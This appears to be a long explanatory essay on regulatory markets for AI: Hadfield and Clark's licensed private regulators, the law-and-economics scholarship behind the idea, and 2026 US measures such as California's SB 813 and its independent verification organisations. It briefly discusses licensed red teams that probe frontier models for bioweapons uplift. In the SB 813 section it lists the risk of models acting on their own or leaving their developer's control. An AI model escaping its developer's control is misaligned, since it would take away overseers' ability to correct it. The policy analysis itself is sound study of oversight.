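# Regulatory markets as an answer to government's lack of AI expertise

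## What a regulatory market is and which problem it answers

A regulatory market is a scheme in which a government requires companies to buy regulatory services from competing private regulators that it licenses and supervises. The government decides what the regulation has to achieve, and the private regulators, which may be firms or nonprofits, decide how to achieve it. They write requirements for the companies that hire them, monitor those companies and penalise violations. The idea of governing artificial intelligence this way comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic.

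Clark and Hadfield have proposed regulatory markets three times. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint from December 2019, works out the scheme for commercial drones. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), released that April, is longer and more general. The law journal *Jurimetrics* published a revised version, Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026), in its Winter 2026 issue. All three build on a model from Hadfield's 2017 book on law for the global economy.

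Hadfield and Clark both listed OpenAI among their affiliations on the preprint, and the scheme would regulate Clark's company, Anthropic, among others. Clark therefore has a stake in how heavy AI regulation is and who carries it out. Other people in the industry like the idea too. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI rules to the companies, called in January 2024 for a market in AI testing firms. None of this refutes the argument, but it is a good reason to check each premise. Hadfield and Clark offer the scheme as one addition to governments' tools, expect it to be wrong for some settings, and write that it is no "magic bullet".

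### Rules without numbers

Part of the difficulty is speed. Hadfield and Clark borrow the term "pacing problem" from the legal scholar Gary Marchant for the lag between the speed of a technology and the speed of the law that governs it. The European Union's AI Act is a fair illustration. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Act became law in June 2024. Work on the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply began in May 2023, and its planners expected to finish in 2026. (Legal scholarship has a pacing problem of its own. When the authors released their preprint, the newest OpenAI language model was GPT-2; by the time the journal version appeared, they had to add a footnote about GPT-5.)

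A faster legislature would still face what the paper calls the technical deficit, a lack of concrete technical requirements that AI developers must meet. The paper compares AI with toys. Under Canada's toy safety rules, an inspector holds a sample of a doll's outer fabric at 45 degrees and touches a flame to it. The doll fails if the fabric catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A manufacturer can run the same test itself to find out whether a doll passes before selling it.

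AI developers have nothing comparable to work from. A guideline may require that a system be "fair", but statisticians have several measures of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once. "Robust" and "explainable" are similarly imprecise. Governments have mostly set out processes for developers to follow instead. Under the EU Act and the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, developers are to identify, assess and reduce the risks of their systems, but how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it remain open. Similarly, under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside a company, the company adopts a policy, chooses its own objectives, and documents what it does about them.

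The figures are missing because AI regulators lack the kind of knowledge that other regulators have built up. Car regulators can draw on long experience of accidents and a mature engineering science, and drug regulators on a long tradition of trials and statistics. Machine learning software is produced by training, and no engineer wrote the rules it follows. Hadfield and Clark contrast a credit model with four parameters, whose behaviour an official could read off and correct, with language models that have billions or trillions. People also value these systems for doing what people cannot do, and use them in ways the designers never tested.

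China has nonetheless set numerical thresholds. Its standard for generative AI services requires developers to keep test banks of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. When tested on a sample of these questions, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. Hadfield and Clark attribute the speed of this work to a one-party state's power to intervene directly in companies, and add that nobody yet knows how the thresholds affect the quality or cost of the systems. The case somewhat weakens their argument, because it shows that a determined state can close part of its technical deficit within a few years. But counting refusals is far easier than measuring how much a model would help a capable criminal.

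Explanations of why governments struggle to regulate AI differ across the writing on regulatory markets. Jankovic (2020), in *What are regulatory markets?*, a plain-language summary from the Toronto institute that Hadfield then directed, attributed the problem to a lack of resources and expertise. In 2023 Hadfield and Clark wrote that legislatures and regulators "lack the specialised technical knowledge" to turn public demands into legal requirements. In the 2026 abstract, these officials only "face significant challenges" in quickly translating legal requirements into technical ones, and the emphasis is on the instruments they use: statutes, regulations and court rulings, all made of text. The difference matters because a government that lacks knowledge can in principle hire people who have it. But if text is the wrong instrument for steering software that changes every few months, hiring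 experts would make the rules better informed without solving the problem.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects this diagnosis, arguing that a well-designed, time-tested legal system rarely needs to respond to new technology, and that rules written for a particular technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent. That seems right for many disputes after the fact, since fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, but it is less help to an engineer who must decide before release how much testing is enough. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress has done too little. They say a "regulatory debt" grew because the federal government relied on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. On their account, officials lack expertise because no such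 agency exists, and licensing private regulators would look like another workaround.

### How the scheme differs from the usual kinds of regulation

Under command-and-control regulation, a government writes specific rules about conduct, equipment or procedure and punishes breaches. California, for instance, requires garages that repair car air conditioning to own refrigerant-identification equipment that meets a named engineering standard. Under performance-based regulation, the government sets a required result, lets the company choose how to achieve it, and punishes failure. Under self-regulation, companies or their associations write and police their own rules, often hoping to keep the government from writing any. Most AI law so far uses a fourth type, management-based regulation, which requires each company to assess its own risks and draw up a plan for dealing with them.

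The Canadian toy rule is closer to performance-based regulation than it looks, because it limits how fast a doll may burn and leaves the choice of fabric to the manufacturer. Prescribing results instead of methods therefore does not by itself fix the technical deficit, since someone still has to define the result in terms an inspector can check.

Under performance-based regulation, government sets goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. In a regulatory market, government still sets the goals, but an independent private regulator chooses the methods, and the regulated company (the "target") has to follow that regulator's requirements. Clark and Hadfield illustrate the difference with the European right to be forgotten, which lets people ask search engines to drop irrelevant or outdated results about them. European law left Google to hear these claims itself, and in 2016 the company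 estimated that its internal panels were judging close to 600 a day. In a regulatory market, Google would have to follow the procedures of an outside body, which Clark and Hadfield call "Search Oversight Inc.". Google could switch to a different regulator, but it would always need to have one.

### The cycle, step by step

The government first sets the required outcomes. Some are metrics, such as a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars or on the share of fraudulent payments that a bank approves. Others are principles, such as a rule that hiring software must not have an unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups. The government still makes these decisions through the ordinary political and administrative process.

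Next, the government licenses several private regulators in each field so that they compete. An applicant has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes. The government then requires every company in the field to sign a contract with one of the licensed regulators. A regulator's power over its clients comes from that contract and from a state authorisation to impose requirements and collect fines.

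A private regulator may work in the traditional way, with written rules, inspections and penalties. But Hadfield and Clark also want investors to pay for regulatory technology, meaning tools and procedures that carry out the oversight themselves. A regulator of banks might build software that continually samples transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems perform. A regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning on driving data to find behaviour that raises the risk of a crash, and perhaps modify the car's algorithms.

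The government audits private regulators' results. It might compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators, draw random samples of bank transactions to look for money laundering, or hire people to attack drones that a regulator has passed as secure. If a regulator's clients do badly, the government can add conditions to its licence, suspend it, or revoke it. The government also has to keep the market competitive, if necessary by capping each regulator's share of clients and making it easy for companies to switch regulators.

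Under the proposal, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how far they meet the public goals, because every licence holder must meet them. The licence sets a minimum standard, and a company has no reason to pay extra for a regulator that goes well beyond it. If the government can measure results, a regulator has to be efficient to charge less, and everybody gains. Otherwise, a regulator may be cheap because it is lenient, and neither it nor the company has much reason to point this out.

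Several countries could also license the same regulators. In the paper's illustration, seven regulators offer to check that facial recognition works equally well for different demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's output, and one convenes human panels that work like juries. Canada licenses all seven. Japan licenses all but the jury regulator, because it does not trust that method, and the United Arab Emirates licenses all but the data auditors, for the same reason. A company that hires a data auditor can sell in Canada and Japan, and one that hires a statistical tester can sell in all three countries. A company that prefers the juries must stay out of Japan or hire an additional regulator. Each country keeps its own targets, and no treaty has to reconcile them. Regulators also have more potential clients in a world market than in a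 national one.

### The second aim: control over private standards

Standards bodies could supply the expertise that governments lack, and most governments are trying to leave the detail of regulation to them. These bodies are mostly private organisations that write technical standards by consensus among their members. Hadfield and Clark object that this creates a "democratic deficit", because private actors who answer to no voter end up making political choices. Industry experts staff the technical committees, and most of them work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public also can't easily see the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, on condition that they share them with nobody.

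For many products this hardly matters. The Franklin Institute, a private body, could write safety standards for steam boilers in 1836 without a vote because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing riverboat explosions. Discrimination is different. The same international organisation has published a technical report on bias in AI that sets out statistical metrics, while courts and agencies rely on contested legal concepts and past cases. Engineers have no special claim to decide which approach is right.

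This second aim is why the scheme includes a role for government. A market in AI audits could develop without licences, as it already has to some extent, and it might even reduce the technical deficit. Government licenses the auditors so that they pursue goals a public authority has chosen.

### Licensed red teams for frontier models

Hadfield and Clark's fullest example is the red teaming of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In red teaming, testers try to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. AI companies began by doing this in-house and have since brought in outsiders, including the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. In 2023 Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to examine whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. The service therefore already has demand and its first suppliers. Hadfield and Clark object that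 the companies themselves decide what counts as a good test and a good result.

In one example, the government wants to reduce the risk that someone misuses a frontier model to make biological weapons. It announces when it expects to license independent red-teaming companies, and a date by which every frontier model developer, including open-source developers, must have a paid contract with one of them. It then sets up an expert group to award the licences.

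The group starts from the general principle that a red-teaming company earns a licence only if its work justifies high confidence that a model would not make non-state actors better able to produce such weapons, even under state-of-the-art attacks. Nobody defines "high confidence" or "state-of-the-art" in advance. The expert group gives early guidance to companies that plan to apply, judges the first applicants on what they submit, and then keeps re-examining the licence holders' systems, technology and performance, perhaps often at first. As it gains experience with applicants and licence holders, it adds qualitative requirements or specific metrics to the principle.

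According to the proposal, the new demand would attract funding. Nonprofit research groups would either receive large donations, on roughly the scale OpenAI did at its founding, or become start-ups and raise capital.

This is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows what the right test is, but results are harder to measure for frontier AI than for self-driving cars. Cars crash often enough for an authority to count the crashes and compare one regulator's clients with another's. With frontier AI, the public wants to prevent attacks, and the expert group could learn very little from years without one about which red team was any good. The group has to use a proxy, how well a red team finds weaknesses, and to judge that it needs some idea of what a better red team would have found. The licensing body must therefore have, from its first day, some of the specialists whose shortage in government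 is the reason for the scheme, though fewer than a full public testing programme would need.

### The argument as six premises

AI developers know more about their systems than public officials do. The argument for using regulatory markets to address this expertise gap rests on six claims.

1. **Government lacks the expertise to regulate AI directly.** Clark and Hadfield point to the hearings in Congress on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used data from millions of Facebook profiles in political campaigns, as a demonstration of how little legislators understood. Critics of the scheme often grant the point. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, agrees that government is poorly placed to certify frontier models, although he wants insurers to do the job.

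2. **It cannot hire or organise its way out.** Public bodies struggle to recruit top engineers, and Hadfield and Clark add that engineers on a public payroll would still lack the incentives and support to invent new tools. In the preprint they compared budgets: in 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in all, and Google's parent company Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They admit that the data are coarse. Without this premise, the one before it is only an argument for recruitment.

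3. **Private bodies have the expertise, or can attract it, and they act faster.** Much of the knowledge sits inside the AI companies, and the authors expect people to leave and found regulators, as engineers leave large firms to found start-ups. Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's own safety and policy team doing this. It is a vivid example and a slightly awkward one, since the new firm's natural first customer would be its former employer.

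4. **Competition makes private regulators invent better oversight.** Billions go into making AI more capable, and a Georgetown University group calculated in 2024 that only two percent of AI research concerned safety. A legal duty to buy oversight would give investors a reason to put money on the other side. Standards bodies supply no such pressure, in the authors' view, because once one standard has won a field its owner can stop improving it.

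5. **Judging regulators is easier than regulating companies.** Government would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators in place of a thousand companies, could compare them with each other, and might hear from each about the others' cheating. The authors concede that it would still need technical staff of its own. Weil presses the point: a government able to second-guess the verifiers would have much less reason to use them.

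6. **Enough companies exist to sustain competition.** Each private regulator needs several clients and a real danger of losing them, and the authors accept that two or three developers of a given type of AI would hardly be enough.

Some of these claims could hold while others fail. If governments can recruit the specialists they need, the main reason for using private regulators disappears, though private regulators might still develop better tools. If governments cannot judge results, competition on price becomes dangerous, however expert the private regulators are. Whether the claims hold may also depend on the use of AI. Many companies make hiring software and bank fraud detection systems, which produce thousands of results that an auditor can sample. Only a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, and there are almost no past cases of the catastrophes their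 regulators would exist to prevent.

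## The scholarship on law supplied by private providers

Hadfield worked on markets for law for nearly two decades before she applied the idea to AI. She studied contracts between companies first, then company law, and finally safety regulation. She therefore developed her theory in a field where the parties who choose the rules also live with the results. But the people an unsafe AI system could harm usually have no say in which rules its developer follows, so the theory has to change before it can support a regulatory market.

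### Rules as a product

Hadfield set out the idea in *Privatizing Commercial Law* (2001), an article for the magazine *Regulation*. She accepts that only the state may use force to settle a dispute, but objects to its monopoly on designing the rules and procedures that decide how courts use that force. Because its customers can't go elsewhere, the state has little reason to cut costs or try anything new. Companies can already send disputes to private arbitrators, but in her view arbitrators compete only on procedure, and state law still influences their work.

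In the market she imagines, private firms would sell complete packages of contract law. SimpleContracts Inc. would accept only plain-language contracts, read them strictly and promise a decision within two weeks of a complaint. CarefulContracts Inc. would offer subtler interpretation and fuller procedure. OldReliable Inc. would sell the existing American commercial code, along with its lawyers. Two companies making a deal would pick a provider, and the state would enforce its rules. A provider whose rules were slow or expensive would lose business.

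Some internet companies were already buying something similar. An online business could submit to an audit by CPA WebTrust, a seal programme, and promise to follow its terms. Business customers then had to trust the seal provider instead of the seller. Hadfield argued that the provider would enforce the terms because its seal would otherwise lose its value. She pursued the subject in *Delivering Legality on the Internet* (2004). The seal provider looks much like a private regulator, except that the seller could do without one.

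Hadfield's 2001 article also limits what can be privatised. It separates the economic functions of law from its "justice" functions, which concern the rights of citizens and which a democratic state has to supply itself. She writes that privatisation is justifiable only where efficiency is the sole value at stake, which mostly means dealings between corporations. By this test AI safety would stay with the state, because the point of regulating it is to protect people who have signed no contract. Even in commercial law, she says the state has to enforce the private rules and prevent monopolies, and it may have to write the rules itself where one side of a typical dispute could capture the provider.

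### Guilds, diamond dealers and stock exchanges

Hadfield's precedents go back to the Middle Ages. A merchant who sent goods abroad had to trust agents and debtors he could not watch, and a bad reputation in his home town did little to deter people far away. Merchant guilds responded with common rules, and they collectively cut off trade with any agent who kept the goods and any ruler who let local debtors cheat foreign creditors. Local rulers in turn backed the guilds' power to decide who could trade. The rulers did not know enough about trade to write the rules themselves, but they had power that the merchants lacked outside their own circle. Hadfield does not want to revive the guilds, but she takes from them the lesson that a state can use its power to back rules that others have designed, which is also the central idea of a regulatory market.

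The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described modern examples of privately supplied law in studies of the diamond and cotton trades. New York's diamond dealers settle disputes before their own club's arbitrators, and a dealer who ignores a ruling risks their reputation and membership. Hadfield adds that such associations can keep their law simpler than a court can. When a rule has a loophole, a common-law judge tends to reinterpret the rule, which makes the law a little more complicated each time. A trade association may instead apply the rule as written, let the reputation of the trader who exploited it suffer, and amend the rule later if the loophole looks expensive.

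Stock exchanges went further, because their rules protected investors as well as members. The legal scholar Paul Mahoney has argued that exchanges had good commercial reasons to write such rules, since investors who expect fair treatment trade more. These rules were almost entirely private until the securities laws of the 1930s. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has supervised exchanges since then, and Hadfield observes that they still compete on their rules within the limits the SEC sets. An exchange supervised by the SEC is a closer precedent for a regulatory market than a guild or a diamond club, and Congress added that supervision only after it decided that private rules alone were not enough.

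In the guilds and trade associations, the victim of a breach was usually another member. A cheated diamond dealer can complain to the club, and the other dealers have reason to listen because they may be cheated next. Snyder, in *Private Lawmaking*, points out that private groups often write rules that govern far larger groups, as with credit cards and letters of credit. He argues that we should ask the same questions about these rules that we ask about public law.

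### Delaware and its customers

American company law shows what can happen when the people who buy the law are not the people it protects. A US company may incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders wherever it does business. States earn taxes and fees from incorporation, and Delaware has long attracted more large companies than any other state. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano described this in a 1985 article as a market in which law is the product, and she returned to the subject in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014).

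Scholars have long disagreed about whether competition between states for incorporations works well. William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in 1974 that it produced a race to the bottom: managers choose the state, so states write laws that please managers at the shareholders' expense. Defenders of the competition reply that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which gives managers a reason to choose good law. *The Market for Corporate Law* (Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk, 2002) presents a model that partly supports both sides. In it, competition produces the best rules on matters that have little effect on managers' private benefits, but not on matters that have a substantial effect. Kahan and Kamar (2002) doubted that states competed much, because states other than Delaware stood to gain little from it and hardly tried. *The State of State Competition for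 Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan, 2023) still treated the direction of the race as a scholarly debate.

An AI developer's choice of private regulator resembles a manager's choice of state of incorporation, but the people at risk have even less protection. Shareholders can sell, and the share price reflects their view of the company's governance. A person who might die in an epidemic that somebody planned with a chatbot's help has no similar way to influence the developer. If the result of Bar-Gill and colleagues carries over, competition between private regulators would work well where the developer and the public want the same thing, such as a quicker test with the same accuracy, but badly where safety costs the developer money or delays a release.

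Hadfield thinks states compete poorly in the Delaware market because politicians and officials do not pursue innovations as quickly as entrepreneurs do, or for the same rewards. She and Eric Talley, another scholar of law and economics, developed this view into a formal comparison.

### Two lawmakers on a line

Hadfield and Talley's *On Public versus Private Provision of Corporate Law* (2006) borrows a standard model of how competing sellers choose their positions in a market. Companies sit at different points on a line from 0 to 1, and a company's position, x, represents the law that would suit it best. A lawmaker offers a law at point s. A company that adopts it bears a cost of τ(s − x)² because the law fits imperfectly, where τ measures how expensive a bad fit is. A law twice as far from a company's ideal therefore costs it four times as much.

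Kobayashi and Ribstein (2011), in *Law as a Byproduct*, restate the model in a simpler form, with companies spread evenly along the line. They point out that it assumes private law is as certain to be enforced as a statute, and that a private lawmaker can charge for its law because rivals may not copy the text. Suppose two private lawmakers each choose a position and then a price. If they are close together, companies see little difference between them, and each has to cut its price to keep its customers. Moving apart gives each a group of companies for which the rival is a poor substitute, so it can charge more. In this model the higher price outweighs the loss of customers from the middle, so the lawmakers end up at opposite ends of the line.

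The prices depend on the position of the company that is indifferent between the two laws. If the laws are at 0 and 1 and their prices are p₁ and p₂, that company is at x = ½ + (p₂ − p₁)/2τ, and every company to its left buys the first law. Each private lawmaker then earns the most by charging τ more than the cost of supplying a copy. Hadfield and Talley conclude that private competition produces laws that differ, while competition between governments is likely to produce widespread imitation and little innovation.

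Kobayashi and Ribstein's arithmetic shows that variety does not guarantee a good fit. One law in the middle of the line leaves companies with a total misfit cost of τ/12. A planner with two laws to place would put them at ¼ and ¾ and cut the cost to τ/48. The two private lawmakers put theirs at the ends, which brings the cost back to τ/12 even though a second law has to be drafted. Compared with a single law, companies near the ends gain and companies in the middle lose, so private provision helps immediately only if many companies want something far from the average. Hadfield and Talley conclude that neither kind of competition need lead to the best law and that there are "at least some reasons" to think the private kind may be preferable.

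One of those reasons is that lawmakers can learn from companies' choices. When two different laws are on sale, lawmakers can see how many companies choose each one, which helps them understand what companies want and make the next version fit better. They learn almost nothing if the two laws are the same.

Kobayashi and Ribstein dispute the assumption that private lawmakers can charge for the law they write. US courts have held that authors lose their copyright in a text once a legislature or court makes it law. A drafter therefore either keeps the copyright in a text that courts may not enforce, or loses the income from it when it becomes law. When anyone may copy a text, its price falls to the cost of making a copy, and the drafter cannot recover the cost of writing it. Private law then appears mostly as a byproduct of other activities, such as litigation or lobbying by trade groups. A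 regulatory market largely avoids this problem because private regulators sell testing and inspection along with their rules, and rivals cannot copy those services from a rulebook. The government also requires companies to buy from one of these regulators. The problem could return if a government made private regulators publish their test methods in full.

Talley has continued to argue for privately supplied corporate law, now through agreements between companies and their stockholders. In *Should Corporate Law Go Private?*, Lund and Talley (2025) expect these agreements to produce rules that fit each company better and are less influenced by interest groups, without companies having to move to another state. However, they call the approach "by no means a panacea".

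### Law without a police force

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) uses a model to examine whether people would obey privately written law without a state. In the model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller and pay in advance. The seller can save money by cheating one of them on delivery. There is no court, and a buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period.

Suppose the price is $100 and the seller values next period's income at 90 percent of today's. By Hadfield and Weingast's formulas, a boycott by the cheated buyer alone deters cheating only if cheating would save the seller less than about $47. A boycott by both buyers deters cheating that would save up to about $64. A seller who could save $55 by cheating will therefore be deterred only if the buyer who was not cheated would join the boycott.

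That buyer needs to know that a wrong has occurred, but each buyer judges deliveries by expectations that the other cannot see. An outside institution can solve the problem by classifying conduct as wrongful or not, with reasoning that everybody can follow, which Hadfield and Weingast call a "common logic". The institution needs no power to punish, but its rules have to be general, stable, impersonal and open to new kinds of complaint. Otherwise a buyer has no reason to bear the cost of punishing a wrong done to somebody else. Legal philosophers associate much the same qualities with the rule of law. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, fairly describes the result as an existence proof that legal order without central enforcement is possible in principle.

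Hadfield and Weingast's model supports private regulation less than it may seem to. Its enforcers are customers who can see a bad delivery and expect to suffer from the next one, whereas buyers of an AI system may be content with a product that endangers others. The model also depends on a single shared classification, but several private regulators might classify the same AI system differently. Hadfield and Weingast leave for later work how a community chooses among rival classifiers. In a regulatory market, the outcomes required by the government would have to supply the shared part of the classification.

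### From contracts to regulation

By 2011 Hadfield had moved past the limit she set in 2001. *Decentralizing the Lawmaking Function* (Bone, 2012), the fullest criticism of this literature, cites a 2011 essay in which Hadfield imagines private regimes that replace or supplement public rules on securities and product safety. Public bodies would oversee these regimes only at "a relatively macro level", by setting targets for performance and outcomes. Chapter 10 of *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) contains the regulatory-market model that she and Clark later applied to AI. The libertarian site Law & Liberty took an interest in the book because few people, including libertarians, had thought about specific institutions that might replace government regulation without abolishing the state.

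The model also draws on a branch of regulatory theory called new governance. Its advocates hold that government should use industry's expertise and its wish to save money to reach goals that politics has set. New governance includes performance-based rules, management-based rules and meta-regulation, which Clark and Hadfield describe as companies and officials continually revising the required processes and outcomes as they learn. In all three, the company that knows how to reduce a risk also has a reason to spend less on reducing it. Hadfield and Clark claim that their model goes further towards effective regulation by giving the work to an independent firm.

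Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal's general 2017 model of such arrangements places an intermediary between the regulator and the target, which is also Hadfield and Clark's term for the regulated company. Auditors, certifiers and campaign groups can all act as intermediaries. They may give a regulator expertise or reach that it lacks, but they have interests of their own, and a target that captures the intermediary can escape the regulator without dealing with it. A regulatory market is unusual because the intermediary writes the detailed requirements and the target both picks and pays the intermediary. These features create the competition that Hadfield wants, but they also make capture easier.

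Private regulation can give the people at risk a direct role. After two disasters in Bangladesh, the Tazreen factory fire in 2012 and the Rana Plaza building collapse in 2013, American clothing retailers formed an alliance that wrote safety standards into supply contracts and inspected factories. European retailers signed an accord that went further. Union representatives sat on its board, which an International Labour Organization official chaired, and workers' representatives could enforce its commitments through an arbitrator. Clark and Hadfield cite both the alliance and the accord as private regulation by contract. In a regulatory market for AI, the people at risk would have influence mainly through the government, which sets the required outcomes.

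### When the harm falls on outsiders

Most of company law concerns owners and managers, whose dealings are voluntary and "do not directly affect third parties", according to the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann. Everybody on the line in Hadfield and Talley's model is likewise a customer, and the only misfit that matters is between the law and what customers want. If the line measured the strictness of safety testing for AI models, most developers would want somewhat less strict testing than the public would, because they pay the whole cost of testing but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. A private regulator that loosened its rules to suit them would win business, and in the model this would count as a better fit.

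The advantages of specialisation carry over to AI regulation, since a firm that only tests models can become good at it whoever bears the harm. The advantages of experiment and investment carry over only in part. Private regulators can try different methods, but developers' choices among them show only which methods developers like, so somebody else has to find out which ones work. Requiring developers to buy regulation would bring in money, but without outside pressure much of it could go into making compliance cheaper and little into finding dangers.

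Hadfield's licensing step is meant to supply that pressure. Like the cheated diamond dealer or the disappointed investor in the private systems, the government notices a bad result and takes the regulator's business away. In the model, the licence rules out the part of the line that the public finds unacceptable, and private regulators compete over the rest. Since developers will often prefer the spot closest to the limit, the protection is only as good as the government's ability to set the limit and see who has crossed it.

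Bone considers two ways for a state to supervise privately made law. A legislature could approve each law in advance, which would be slow and would bring back the interest-group politics that private law should avoid. Or it could pass a general statute that permits private lawmaking on certain conditions, with public monitoring. Licensing private regulators is the second kind of supervision, which Bone expects to be expensive because someone has to check each new private rule against the statute. A simple statute makes checking cheaper but lets more bad law through. Hadfield and Clark's "high confidence" condition for red teams is an example of a simple rule of this kind.

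Bone also expects novel private rules to cause more lawsuits, because judges have no precedents for them. He reports some evidence against this from Kobayashi and Ribstein. When American companies could choose between a new legal form and one that came with a large body of partnership law, most chose the new one. The objection is weaker still for frontier AI, because there is hardly any settled law to give up.

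Bone's doubts about Hadfield's division between economic and democratic law are harder to answer. He argues that most laws serve several purposes at once, and that people normally settle which purposes matter through politics. Hadfield and Clark no longer depend on that division. They would keep goals public and leave methods to private providers, which is close to Bone's advice to keep general principles public and leave narrower rules to the market. But choosing a method can also mean choosing a goal. A red team that stops after 200 hours without finding a serious weakness has decided how much remaining risk is tolerable, even if no one wrote that decision down.

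A much angrier critic, the lawyer Peter Kalis, thought that Hadfield would let the strongest companies write their own law. *The Hadfield Tunnel* (Kalis, 2012) replies to an article in which she drew on interviews with the chief lawyers of Silicon Valley companies. He found her approach hard to reconcile with democracy and the rule of law, and compared it with American business in the late nineteenth century. Kalis ran a law firm with 2,000 lawyers and had an obvious interest in the existing system, but his worry applies better to frontier AI than to contract law, because so few companies would be buying regulatory services. Hadfield has since added safeguards. In *More Markets, More Justice* (2019) she still wants providers of rules to compete on cost and quality, but says that legal rules need special protection. Clark and Hadfield object to self-regulation because it leaves power with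 "commercial entities with a conflict of interest", an objection Kalis might accept.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not keep the safeguards of some other proposals in this tradition. It describes licensed private bodies that would try to prevent the kinds of harm for which victims can now sue. These bodies would compete with each other, and the private system as a whole would compete with existing law. AI companies would judge for themselves which system was better. They would choose freely, as in the 2001 article, but other people bear much of the risk from AI. A company would probably join because the private system suited it, so its decision would be poor evidence that the system protected anyone else. The proposal does suggest keeping the private bodies independent by making staff sell their holdings in the industry, barring recent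 industry employees from the boards, and capping the share of staff who come from AI companies.

Finally, Bone worries that buyers and sellers in a market for law may innovate before they understand the consequences, some of which are irreversible. Commercial law can usually recover from such mistakes, because a company that bought bad contract rules loses some money and changes provider. With frontier AI, the first serious mistake could be the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent.

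## Private regulators, verifiers and auditors: what the laws of 2026 provide for

American legislatures passed several laws in 2026 that rely on private bodies to check AI developers, and bills in Congress would go further. None of them creates a regulatory market as Hadfield and Clark describe it. The private bodies have similar names but very different powers, so they are easiest to compare by what each may decide.

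Suppose an AI developer has publicly promised not to release a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, under rules written by someone else, such as a legislature or the developer itself. A verifier chooses its own tests for the danger and reports what it finds. A certifier grants or refuses an approval that has legal effect, such as permission to sell the model or an advantage in court. A private regulator writes requirements that bind the developer, so it can demand more tests or a delay and penalise a refusal.

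Auditors, verifiers, certifiers and private regulators differ in how far they make up for government's lack of AI expertise. An auditor needs a rule clear enough to check, and few such rules exist for AI. A verifier can supply the missing tests, but the developer may ignore its report. A certifier can withhold its certificate, so its influence depends on how much the developer wants one. A private regulator's clients must have a regulator and comply with its requirements.

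Most of the new laws and bills use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO), but people mean different things by it. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares IVOs to the accounting firms that audit company books and describes their job as checking that developers follow the law. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, instead calls them "effectively super-auditors" who would judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

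### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed an opt-in version of the idea in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that joined a licensed private organisation would receive a certificate that legally protected them from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing their models. If the organisation caught a developer breaking its rules, it could revoke the certificate and the legal protection, but it would have no power over developers that never joined.

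California's SB 813 began as a similar proposal. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and the nonprofit Fathom was its sponsor, the California term for an outside group that promotes a bill. According to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version would have had the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant had to submit a plan that ensured acceptable mitigation of risk, including risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from models that act on their own or leave their developer's control. Once designated, an organization would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that failed its requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer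 had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

These organisations were certifiers, despite the word "regulatory" in their name, because developers did not have to use them. This version of SB 813 was still the closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme, because the state would have judged private bodies by whether their plans controlled the risk and let them choose the methods.

### How SB 813 lost its commission

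The next version dropped both the certificates and the presumption in court. It proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, which would designate IVOs. By June 2026 the proposed commission had seven members and was to write two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would define what California law required, and an advanced safety standard would describe systems that substantially exceeded it. IVOs would apply the advanced standards, which independent experts could propose to the commission.

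The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people on a public commission could not have the expertise to judge technical standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Lack of government expertise is also the argument for regulatory markets, but the Chamber did not recommend licensed private regulators. Instead, it praised the established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Assembly committee suggested giving the commission more staff or adding working groups to draft individual standards.

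The legislature eventually deleted the commission and both tiers of standards but kept the working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Chamber's letter may have contributed to these changes. After the debate about expertise, the bill provided for less public oversight, with no stronger private oversight to replace it. The state senate approved the final version 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, although one essay from August 2026 had described the bill as having failed.

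### What SB 813 provides

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Newsom signed. The law gives the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

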